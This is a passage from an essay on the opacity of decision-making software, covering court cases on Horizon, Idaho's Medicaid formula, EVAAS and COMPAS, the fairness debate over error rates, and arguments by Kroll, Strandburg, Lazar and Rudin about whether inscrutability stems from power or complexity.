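English law made the subpostmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output as evidence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, and Parliament agreed in 1999. Stephen Mason argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that the commission wrongly based its recommendation on simple breath-alcohol testers. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

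A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the evidence she needs is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The rule therefore places the burden on the person who knows least about the system and gives its controller no reason to look for faults. The ministry instead attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, New Law Journal reported. Those failures happened, but a prosecutor who had to prove that Horizon worked could hardly have concealed the log.

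Reform has been slow. In February 2026, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a member of the House of Lords argued that defendants cannot take on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box". The following month, Hansard records, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption but withdrew it after the minister promised to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that this left an "absurdity" in place.

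The government's main worry, which it had already raised in 2024, is that a new burden of proof could obstruct prosecutors, because nearly all criminal cases rely to some extent on computer evidence. Baroness Kidron replied, according to Hansard, that evidence so pervasive should not be above the law. The government's worry is reasonable if prosecutors would have to prove the soundness of every telephone that stored a text message. But Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory procedure. He added, according to Hansard, that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

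The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the committee approved draft rules on computer evidence, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The committee's next set of amendments, most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged, and the presumption was still law on that date. By then the state had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (2026).

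### Idaho's care budgets and Houston's teachers

Horizon's owners withheld what they knew about their system, whereas nobody had properly examined the one used by the state of Idaho. Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people with low incomes or disabilities, used it to set a yearly budget for each of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Around 2011, many of these budgets fell sharply. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the state had calculated them, officials replied that the formula was a trade secret.

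The lawyers sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a federal court made the state hand over the formula. It was a regression formula, which multiplies each of a person's answers to an assessment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In Jay Stanley's *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, says the state fitted the weights to records of past spending after throwing out about two thirds of them because of gaps or errors. In 2016 the judge, Lynn Winmill, held that the formula set budgets arbitrarily and violated the participants' right to due process. He ordered the state to correct it and test it regularly.

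A statistician with the formula and the data could have found the fault in an afternoon. The officials who claimed trade secrecy had never checked whether the formula gave people enough to live on, so they may not have known about the fault. Secrecy hid their failure to check as well as the formula.

Disclosure went much less far in Houston. The school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS, and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. EVAAS compares the test results of a teacher's pupils with results predicted from their earlier tests and other pupils' progress. SAS treated the source code as a trade secret, and the district didn't have a copy. The district conceded that nobody could independently verify a teacher's score.

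In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to challenge their scores. He did not order SAS to publish its code, reasoning that a public body can stop basing dismissals on a secret formula while the company keeps its secret. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

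The case also showed that secrecy was not the only obstacle to checking a score. EVAAS calculates all the scores together, so a teacher who had her own data and the full code would still have needed every other teacher's data to check her result. The district had told teachers that it would not correct an individual mistaken score, because changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis at considerable cost and might change everyone else's score. The district could have chosen a simpler method.

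### The COMPAS score in court

Lawyers and statisticians have argued more about COMPAS than about any other system of this period. Northpointe, renamed equivant in 2017, sells it to American courts and prisons. COMPAS rates a defendant from 1 to 10 on how likely he is to offend again, using his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire. The company doesn't disclose how COMPAS weighs them.

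In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose calculation was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the information that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of the weights.

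Justice Shirley Abrahamson added in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The judges ruled without understanding the program, partly because her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe, the one party that understood it, submit a brief.

Checking the inputs is of little use to someone who doesn't know how they affect the result. Wexler's magazine article *Code of Silence* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, who was refused parole after COMPAS gave him a high score. He found that an official had filled in one of the answers wrongly, which is the kind of check the Wisconsin court had in mind. But he couldn't show the board how much the mistake mattered, because the weight of that answer was a trade secret. Someone with access to the program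 could have found out quickly by asking Felten's what-if question, which meant running his case again with only that answer changed, but Rodríguez had no such access.

### What outsiders learned without the code

Journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, studied COMPAS without Northpointe's help. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They then searched court records to see which of about 7,000 defendants faced new charges within two years. They had less than black-box access because they couldn't run the program on cases of their own.

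The journalists counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. COMPAS had given such a score to 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23 per cent of white defendants who did not. These shares are the *false positive rates*. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. COMPAS had given a low score to 48 per cent of white reoffenders, compared with 28 per cent of Black reoffenders.

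Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, so the relevant figure is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. In ProPublica's data, the PPV was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, so a flag indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

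Both sides had their figures right. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a program with the same PPV for both will generally make different errors about them. The proof takes a few lines. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend (the base rate), and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. The number of correctly flagged people is then

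TP = TPR × p × N

The PPV is the number of correct flags divided by all flags, TP / (TP + FP), where FP stands for the people flagged by mistake. Solving for FP gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The number of people who do not reoffend is (1 − p) × N. Dividing FP by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose that in both groups 60 per cent of the people flagged reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the program flags 65 per cent of reoffenders (a TPR of 0.65). If half of the first group reoffends, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 43 per cent. If 40 per cent of the second group reoffends, p/(1 − p) is two thirds and the rate is 29 per cent. Despite the equal PPV and TPR, a person who does not reoffend is about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

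A designer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To raise the second group's false positive rate to 43 per cent at the same PPV, the program would have to flag about 97 per cent of that group's reoffenders, against 65 per cent in the first group. Only a program that never flagged anyone by mistake would avoid this trade-off.

The Broward figures fit the formula. About 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. Substituting the white base rate while keeping the PPV and TPR for Black defendants lowers their false positive rate from 45 to 27 per cent. Most of the gap that ProPublica found corresponds to the difference in base rates, and the remaining few points correspond to differences in PPV and TPR.

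The formula does not depend on how COMPAS works, and it applies equally to a human judge. Northpointe could have published every line of code without settling which error rate a fair system should equalise, since that is a moral and political question. The code also would not have shown whether the base rates are sound, because they come from records of whom the police arrested and prosecutors charged. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

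### Two facts about a defendant

Courts might accept a secret program if it were much more accurate than anything they could inspect. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used ProPublica's data to test whether COMPAS had such an advantage. They gave short descriptions of 1,000 defendants to people recruited online with no special training, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Twenty people judged each case, and their majority answer was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS.

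Dressel and Farid then fitted one simple formula that used seven facts about each defendant and another that used only age and number of previous convictions. Both were right about 67 per cent of the time. A more flexible method did no better. A clerk could apply the second formula with a pocket calculator, and a defendant could see the reason for his score. The racial gap in false positives remained, as one would expect from Chouldechova's result.

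Dressel and Farid had written that COMPAS could use as many as 137 facts about a defendant. Equivant replied that this was misleading, because the risk score used only six inputs and the rest of the questionnaire assessed what help a person needed. It also said the study further confirmed that COMPAS predicted reoffending well. The reply did not help the company's case for secrecy, since it revealed, two years after Loomis lost his appeal, that the calculation he had been unable to examine combined about half a dozen quantities.

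Two programs can be right equally often about different people, so the study's two-fact formula doesn't show how COMPAS arrived at any particular score. Rodríguez couldn't have used it to find out how his wrong answer had affected his score. The study's result also doesn't apply to tasks where a complex model predicts much better than a simple one. But it does show that, in Broward County at least, courts gained no visible accuracy by accepting a secret formula.

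### Hidden because they were simple

Most of the programs in these disputes were easy to understand once somebody could see them. Idaho's formula was a weighted sum, COMPAS by its maker's account used six inputs, and Horizon's faults were ordinary bugs that engineers had already recorded. This simplicity may be part of the reason for the secrecy, since a vendor can charge more for a mysterious program than for simple arithmetic. NYU Engelberg Center's *Trade Secret* notes that companies can use trade secrets to hide that a system is much less sophisticated than it appears, and ABA Journal makes a similar point about substandard forensic tools.

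Some owners have cited their software's complexity as a reason not to disclose it. Mark Perlin, whose company makes the DNA program TrueAllele, estimated that it had about 170,000 lines of code and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read them all. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court still ordered the company to let a defence expert examine the code. Perlin's estimate covers reading every line, which an expert may not need to do. Adams had found the fault in New York's program by looking for the parts that mattered.

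The cases are a poor test of the necessity claim. All of these programs did arithmetic or statistics that people had specified, and even EVAAS, the most complicated of the statistical models, was hard to check mainly because it needed so much data. None was a neural network like the bank's, whose weights even the people who trained it cannot interpret. The court cases also favour the power claim, since lawyers win by finding a fault they can explain to a judge. Secrecy can clearly make a program opaque to a competent reader who would otherwise have understood it easily. Whether complexity can do the same depends on how well such a reader can understand a large trained model with full access to it.

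## 2018: Kroll's argument that no system is wholly inscrutable

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argued that people who call a trained model incomprehensible should ask why somebody thought it good enough to use, rather than try to follow its calculation. The bank's engineers may be unable to say what the fifty units of their network stand for. But somebody at the bank decided to lend money based on its scores, presumably for reasons, and a court or regulator can demand those reasons and judge them.

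Kroll uses "inscrutability" and "opacity" almost interchangeably for any failure to understand a system, including failures caused by mere secrecy. The court cases had already shown that secrecy makes simple programs opaque. The real test of his view is whether it holds for inscrutability in the narrow sense, the opacity that remains when a system is open to inspection.

### The argument in five steps

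Kroll does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People build and operate software for a purpose.
2. Anyone who deploys a system has judged it fit for that purpose.
3. That judgement rests on reasons, such as the design, the test results and the rejected alternatives, and other people can demand to see them.
4. A person who has those reasons understands the system well enough to govern it.
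5. So when the people affected by a system cannot understand it, the cause is their relation to the controller, who has kept the reasons back or never worked them out properly.

The first two premises are fairly safe. The third is weaker than it looks, because Kroll says only that some effort to choose the right tool exists "at least at an informal level" for every system, and a manager's hunch would qualify. He never states the fourth premise separately, but his argument depends on it, and most objections to the argument are to this premise.

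Kroll argues that people who say nobody can understand a system's actions make a "category error", because they treat a tool as if it carried the values and responsibilities of the people who designed and deployed it. The idea comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries, then asks where the university is, as though it were one more building. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, use Ryle's example to criticize the phrase "black box" in a similar way. They think the phrase leads people to look for political meaning inside the code, and they point out that drivers for ride-hailing companies learn to exploit surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm. But they also accept that machine learning works through opacity, because it finds patterns in more dimensions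 than people can picture. So a person can agree that there is a category error and still think inscrutability is a necessary feature of complex software.

The charge is fair against anyone who argues that nobody is responsible for the network because nobody can follow it, but it does not fit the refused applicant. The visitor's question has no answer because he has misunderstood what a university is. The applicant's question, "Why did I get this score?", makes sense because it had an answer under the bank's old three-condition rule. If the network allows no comparable answer, the reason is a difference between the two programs rather than confusion on the applicant's part.

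### Design records and measured results

Kroll borrowed two terms from logic to describe two ways of understanding software. In logic, an intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for membership, such as "everyone who earns at least $30,000", while an extensional definition lists the members.

*Intensional understanding* means knowing a system's goals, requirements, design and mechanism, and why its makers chose them. Kroll would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the makers considered, why they rejected them, and how they know that the finished system does what they intended. He took much of this from safety engineering. Aircraft designers start from *invariants*, properties that must always hold. For example, if moving a control must always move the matching surface on the wing, they may fit several motors to that surface in case one fails. A reviewer who knows the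 invariant can see why the extra motors are there and judge whether there are enough. Makers of safety-critical software also write an *assurance case*, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

*Extensional understanding* comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll thought it necessary because design records seldom reach the people who need them, and because designers can't foresee everything. His main example is ProPublica's study of COMPAS. Measurement also detects *concept drift*, a change in the world that makes old data misleading, as when a bank trains its network during a boom and keeps using it in a recession. He granted that no audit is guaranteed to uncover a program's whole mechanism, for reasons related to Rice's theorem.

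Each kind of understanding makes up for gaps in the other. Suppose the bank measures its results and finds that it underrates a minority. If it raises every score in that group, it may lend to people who can't repay while still refusing people who could, and the extra defaults would hurt the group it meant to help. To do better, the bank has to know what its scores are supposed to measure and why they fail to measure it for these applicants.

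A regulator with a complete file of both kinds may well know enough to decide whether to allow the network, but she won't know which unusual applicant will get an absurd score next week.

### Advertisements, clothes and individual explanations

One of Kroll's examples is online advertising, where it is hard to tell why a company showed a particular person a particular advertisement at a particular time. Companies still spend heavily on these systems because they can measure clicks and profits. Kroll calls the inability to explain a single advertisement "merely a design choice".

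The example doesn't establish that much. Clicks and profits show that the system serves the company's purpose, but they don't explain why a user keeps seeing advertisements for payday loans. The company could keep better records. Kroll points out that computers are deterministic, so engineers who plan for it can make any program repeat exactly what it did, even one that uses random numbers. Somebody could then replay the moment and ask what-if questions. But nobody can put a neural network's calculation into words, even after replaying it.

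Kroll's other example is a credit model, which may well learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and repay more often. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant who heard about the rule could borrow a suit. Kroll concludes that a competent review should reject the model, however strong the correlation.

This is easy when clothing is on the list of inputs. If the bank feeds video interviews into a network, clothing won't be on the list, and the reviewer must first suspect that the network responds to it. She can then test this by changing the clothes in the pictures. Kroll acknowledges that understanding a learned system may take careful experiments or new data.

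Kroll doesn't think a right to individual explanations remedies opacity. An explanation of one decision usually describes the mechanism but not whether it suited the task. A program can also give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and people tend to believe machines. Explanations given one at a time hide patterns too. A bank could truthfully tell every refused applicant that their debts were too high without revealing that it refuses twice as many people on one side of town as on the other. An explanation also gives the applicant no power over the rule. Kroll would rather make controllers publish their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking the system adequate.

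These are good reasons to want more than individual explanations, but they don't show that people can do without such explanations. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, needed to know how much that answer had changed his score. He could not have learned this from any publication about the system's general adequacy. Kroll himself mentions the American credit laws that require lenders to notify people of adverse decisions, and those laws exist for people in Rodríguez's position.

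### How to check a rule without seeing it

Controllers often object that disclosure would give away a trade secret or help people cheat. Kroll and six colleagues had already weakened this excuse in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They wanted outsiders to be able to check *procedural regularity*, meaning roughly that the controller fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everybody. One of their examples was the American visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel its results because, through a programming error, most of the winners came from people who applied in the first two days.

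They proposed two tools from cryptography. A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope. Before it decides any case, the bank publishes a number computed from its rule and some secret random numbers. Nobody can work out the rule from the published number, and the bank can't later claim that it committed to a different rule. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows a person that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to her facts, gives her result.

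A simple weighted sum shows how the two can fit together. Suppose the bank's secret rule gives 3 points for each thousand dollars of income and takes away 2 for each thousand of debt. Everyone knows two numbers, g and h, and a large prime p. All the multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by p, and g⁻² is the number that cancels g² in this arithmetic. The bank picks secret random numbers r and s and publishes two commitments, one for each weight:

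A = g³ · h^r

B = g⁻² · h^s

The random numbers disguise the weights. The bank could pass off A as a commitment to another weight only if it knew which power of g equals h, and no known method can find that on today's computers if p is large and well chosen. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10 raises A to the power 40 and B to the power 10, and multiplies the results:

A⁴⁰ · B¹⁰ = g^(3×40 − 2×10) · h^(40r + 10s) = g¹⁰⁰ · h^(40r + 10s)

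The bank tells her that her score is 100 and gives her the number 40r + 10s. She uses these two numbers to calculate the right-hand side and compares it with her own product. If they match, the bank used the weights it had committed to. She learns nothing about the weights 3 and −2 beyond what she can infer from the score.

Two applicants who compared scores could still work out both weights. To prevent this, a bank could prove only that a score is above the cut-off, but that takes a more elaborate proof. The loan network also needs a more elaborate proof, because its units replace negative sums with zero. Cryptographers have general methods for such cases, though larger computations take more work to prove.

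These tools would have helped in some of the court disputes. Northpointe, for example, could have kept its formula secret and still proved that it scored Eric Loomis with the same formula as everyone else. A controller can also prove that the sealed rule has other properties, such as ignoring race as an input, if somebody can state the property precisely. But the proof works equally well whether the rule is three sensible conditions, an unreadable network or something arbitrary, so an outsider can trust that a system is consistent without understanding it. That supports Kroll's view that a person can justify relying on a system without following its mechanism, but it is not evidence that anybody could follow the mechanism.

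### From "wholly" to "any"

Taken literally, the claim that no system is wholly inscrutable is true but not very interesting. Nobody deploys a program without knowing something about its inputs, outputs and purpose. Even Burrell, who called her digit network opaque, could describe its purpose, data and weights in detail. The claim that inscrutability is necessary requires only that *some* opacity remains.

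Kroll also makes the much stronger claim that "Any inscrutability or opacity, then, is the product of power dynamics". The five steps support this only if the controller's reasons supply every kind of understanding people could want, and Kroll's own concessions suggest that they don't. He writes that he is not claiming "all systems are of necessity understandable", that learned systems are generally difficult to understand mechanistically, and that nobody has settled how to test them from the inside. He calls the barrier illusory because the controller chose, perhaps out of laziness, to apply a learning method without asking what the results should capture, but the barrier still exists even if somebody chose to create it.

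If the borrowers owned the bank, hid nothing from one another, and trained the same network, its fifty units would be just as hard to read, even though no powerful controller would be facing powerless applicants. Kroll can answer that the owners should have kept their three conditions. But if no simple rule predicts repayment as well as the network does, the owners can't get the better predictions without the opacity.

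Choosing to deploy a system does make somebody answerable for it. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadied a patient's mood. They were responsible for the prescriptions, but their power over patients didn't cause their ignorance of how the drug worked. Kroll also uses medicine as an example of a field where nobody can foresee every outcome and the law still punishes carelessness. The comparison supports holding people answerable much better than it supports the claim that power produces all opacity.

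Kroll called it "malpractice" when a controller deploys inadequate technology and then pleads that nobody could have understood it. A mistake counts as malpractice only if more responsible behaviour would have avoided the harm, and Kroll admitted that almost nobody had explored what responsible behaviour consists of. This gap is serious because American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customary practice of their profession. Kroll observed that poorly documented software development is remarkably common, so a standard based on custom would excuse it. Courts have sometimes required more than custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most other owners didn't supply radios either.

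### The Boeing 737 MAX

Kroll deals with complexity mainly in a footnote. He writes that inscrutability arising from complexity is also a choice, because many complex systems, such as those in aviation, come with robust guarantees of safety or performance. His paper appeared on 15 October 2018. Two weeks later, a nearly new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

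In both accidents, a program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down. The MAX had larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when it was already pointing steeply into the oncoming air. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS lowered the nose in normal flight, then activated again after the pilots had raised it.

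Boeing had reasons for judging MCAS fit for its purpose. According to a 2020 report on the aircraft's design and certification by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It also increased how far the program could move the tail, and important officials at the regulator didn't know about the change.

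MCAS was not hard to understand. Investigators identified its part in the first crash within weeks, and a pilot could grasp it in a few minutes once somebody described it. So the crashes don't show that complexity makes software inscrutable. They fit rather well with the claim that inscrutability is a product of power, since Boeing knew about MCAS and kept it out of the pilots' manual.

They count more strongly against the idea that a controller who judges a system fit for use must understand it. Boeing went through an elaborate approval process under a regulator's supervision, and its reasons were still false. Someone who demanded those reasons would have received the assumption about four seconds, but would also have needed the simulator result to see what was wrong with it.

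The footnote also shifts from understanding a system to guaranteeing its safety, which is different. Backup parts and alternative programs make flying safer without helping anyone understand the system. Boeing's repair of MCAS did the same by making it compare both sensors and act only once per event. Aviation's guarantees also depend on written requirements. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, makers of critical programs are expected to trace their code to those requirements, and nobody can do that for the loan network's 1,101 weights. Aviation is therefore weak evidence about trained models.

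### When the controller doesn't know either

Kroll is right about Müller's "shallow" opacity, where a bank knows why it refused someone a credit card but won't say. His argument is weaker for "standard" opacity, where the experts don't know either. Müller argues that people who ask why they were refused want reasons that justify the refusal, and that a bank using an opaque system has none to give.

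Kroll's best reply is that the bank can justify relying on the network by pointing to its record. That justifies the policy but not an individual refusal. If the network is right about 95 per cent of applicants, the record doesn't show whether a refused man is one of the other 5 per cent.

Kroll has a better reply to Müller's "deep" opacity, which concerns privacy. Suppose a hospital wants to publish patient records without names. On Müller's view the patients can't give informed consent, because nobody can tell them what the records might one day reveal.

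But a controller can sometimes avoid the problem by design, as Müller himself explains. The hospital asks each patient whether she has some condition and lets her toss a coin in private. If it lands heads she tells the truth, and if it lands tails she answers yes or no at random. When a share p of the patients have the condition, the share y who answer yes will be about

y = p/2 + 1/4

so the hospital can estimate p as 2y − 1/2. If 35 per cent answer yes, about 20 per cent have the condition. A patient with the condition answers yes three times out of four, and a patient without it one time out of four. Her yes can therefore multiply the odds that she has the condition by three at most, whatever methods or data anyone brings to it later. The hospital pays for this with a less precise estimate, but it can now promise a definite limit. Müller ends by writing that avoiding standard and deep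 opacity would require massive changes in data science but is not impossible, which is close to Kroll's own position.

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) focuses on the people who make a rule rather than the people subject to it. She agrees with much of Kroll's argument. A public agency that adopts a trained model can explain which questions it gave the model, which outcome the model predicts, which facts the model uses, and how officials should combine the output with their own judgement. It can also keep a record of the training data and the tests. American rulemaking is already a working example of what Kroll recommends. Agencies have to publish the reasons for a proposed regulation, invite comments and respond to the main criticisms. Judges who lack the technical expertise to assess the regulation itself can still check whether the agency considered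 the evidence and the alternatives.

Strandburg argues that the agency can't explain how the model gets from the facts to the prediction, and that this hampers the agency as much as the public. People who read a written rule can imagine an unusual case and see how the rule would apply. Neither they nor the officials who apply an unreadable model can do this with the model. A judge can enforce a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing the reason for it, but she can't sensibly decide when to depart from a recommended sentence unless she knows what it is based on.

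Her main example is a neural network that researchers trained to sort pneumonia patients by risk. It performed very well in tests. The researchers also used the same data to train a less accurate model that people could read, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients are in great danger, but most of them had recovered because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The network had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers worried that it had also learned other patterns that did not appear in the readable model, and they had no way to find out.

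No controller was hiding anything in this case, and the people in charge lacked the knowledge themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that *any* opacity comes from power. Kroll's defenders can reply that the fault lay in the data. A doctor who asked how hospitals treat asthma patients might have predicted the problem, and Strandburg agrees that the team could in principle have predicted it too. Somebody could also have given the network the same patient with and without asthma and compared the results. But the team would have thought to run that test only if they already suspected asthma, and they came to suspect it by reading the other model.

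Some of the ignorance Strandburg describes does come from power. Many agencies buy their models from outside companies under confidentiality agreements, so officials know less about the models than the companies' engineers do. Better contracts would fix that, but they would not make the network understandable.

### Power as the reason why opacity matters

A critic of Kroll can agree that power is the central issue and still deny that it causes all opacity. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, counts secrecy, complexity and inscrutability as separate sources of opacity, and thinks the models behind systems such as ChatGPT are inherently inscrutable. He appeals to power to explain why opacity is wrong.

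Lazar argues that governments and large companies use software to govern people, and that nobody may govern without authority from the governed. People can't give that authority, limit it or take it back unless they can find out how those in power use it. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter and can't prove that she holds the post. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority.

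On this view, those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected. This addresses the worry about cheating, because a tax office could explain its fraud detection to elected representatives in private without revealing it to tax evaders.

One of Lazar's cases is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent thousands of demands to repay supposedly overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and received benefits for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, and so to have claimed benefits while working. Anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake.

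Lazar agrees with Kroll that citizens don't need technical explanations of how a model works internally. But he also wants them to know whether the system responds to facts that matter, and whether a slight change in the input would have reversed the result. Citizens could learn this from the rule in Robodebt's case, but with a network somebody has to find out by experiment and may not succeed. Lazar's demands are therefore more technical than his conclusion suggests.

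He also identifies a limit on learning from outcomes. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a high risk score, nobody will know whether the defendant would have offended if released. A bank likewise never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. These outcomes are missing for the people with most reason to complain, and a controller can't supply them by being more open. Lazar therefore resists comparing predictive systems to a medicine that works although nobody knows how. Researchers can test the medicine in trials, and patients usually have grounds to trust that their doctors share their goals. Neither is generally true when a government predicts people's behaviour.

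Kroll could reply that the source of the opacity makes little difference to a citizen. If an authority may not use a system it can't explain, it must either explain the system or find another. But the source matters to lawmakers, because secrecy and complexity call for different remedies.

### Human deciders are opaque too

Kroll remarks in passing that people don't understand how humans make decisions either. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues built an argument on this point in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They reviewed evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent and worried that regulators were holding software to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by an applicant's clothes and never know it. A judge may settle on the outcome she thinks fair and then search for a precedent to support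 it. Both will give reasons if asked, but those reasons may have had little to do with the decision.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, but people do seem to judge AI and human decisions differently. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) describes, think people worry less about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them.

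The second premise is weaker. Strandburg replies that the law makes officials give reasons *because* human minds are inscrutable and prone to bias. A judge must state grounds that a higher court can test against the law and the evidence, rather than report what went on in her brain. Having to state those grounds may also make her more careful. If the bank's network can't produce such grounds, it lacks a safeguard that the judge provides, even if her brain is no easier to read.

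Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. Whether or not their particular cases hold up, scale is one plausible reason to ask more of software. A prejudiced judge does harm in her own court, but Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

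The comparison with human deciders supports Kroll in one respect. Courts, hospitals and banks have long supervised people without being able to read their minds, by demanding reasons, keeping records and checking results, so it is possible to govern a decision maker without knowing the mechanism. But a judge's mind is hard to read no matter who employs her. If trained networks are opaque in the same way, as the double-standard argument suggests, then part of their opacity doesn't come from power either.

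## From 2019: whether complex models can be replaced by simple ones

The bank's network is opaque by choice if the three written conditions would have worked as well. Kroll thought controllers often make such choices carelessly, but he didn't measure how often a simpler model would have been enough.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models can very often replace complex ones. Her 2018 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal the following year, called for interpretable models wherever a prediction can seriously affect someone's life. Rudin rejects as a myth the common belief that models must trade performance for explainability, above all for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have plain meanings, such as income or number of convictions. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and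 good public policy*, by contrast, warns that neural networks often force this trade-off. In Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Being able to read the results improved accuracy more, because it exposed mistakes in the data.

She also thinks it is a mistake to keep the complex model and explain it afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten. If they always agreed, the simpler model could replace the complex one. The simpler model may also use different facts. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in American data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. Rudin accuses ProPublica of wrongly concluding from such an approximation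 that COMPAS depends on race. Her criticism applies to the formula the journalists fitted to the scores, not to the error rates they counted.

### A rule list and a point score

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS found in the Broward County data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
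3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rule 1 doesn't apply to a man of 22 with three previous offences, but rule 2 does, so the model predicts an arrest. If a clerk has recorded one offence too many, correcting the record won't change the prediction, but if the clerk has recorded two too many, it will. Glenn Rodríguez could not find out whether a mistake would make a difference to his COMPAS score. The man can also see that the prediction will change when he turns 24, which he may reasonably think absurd.

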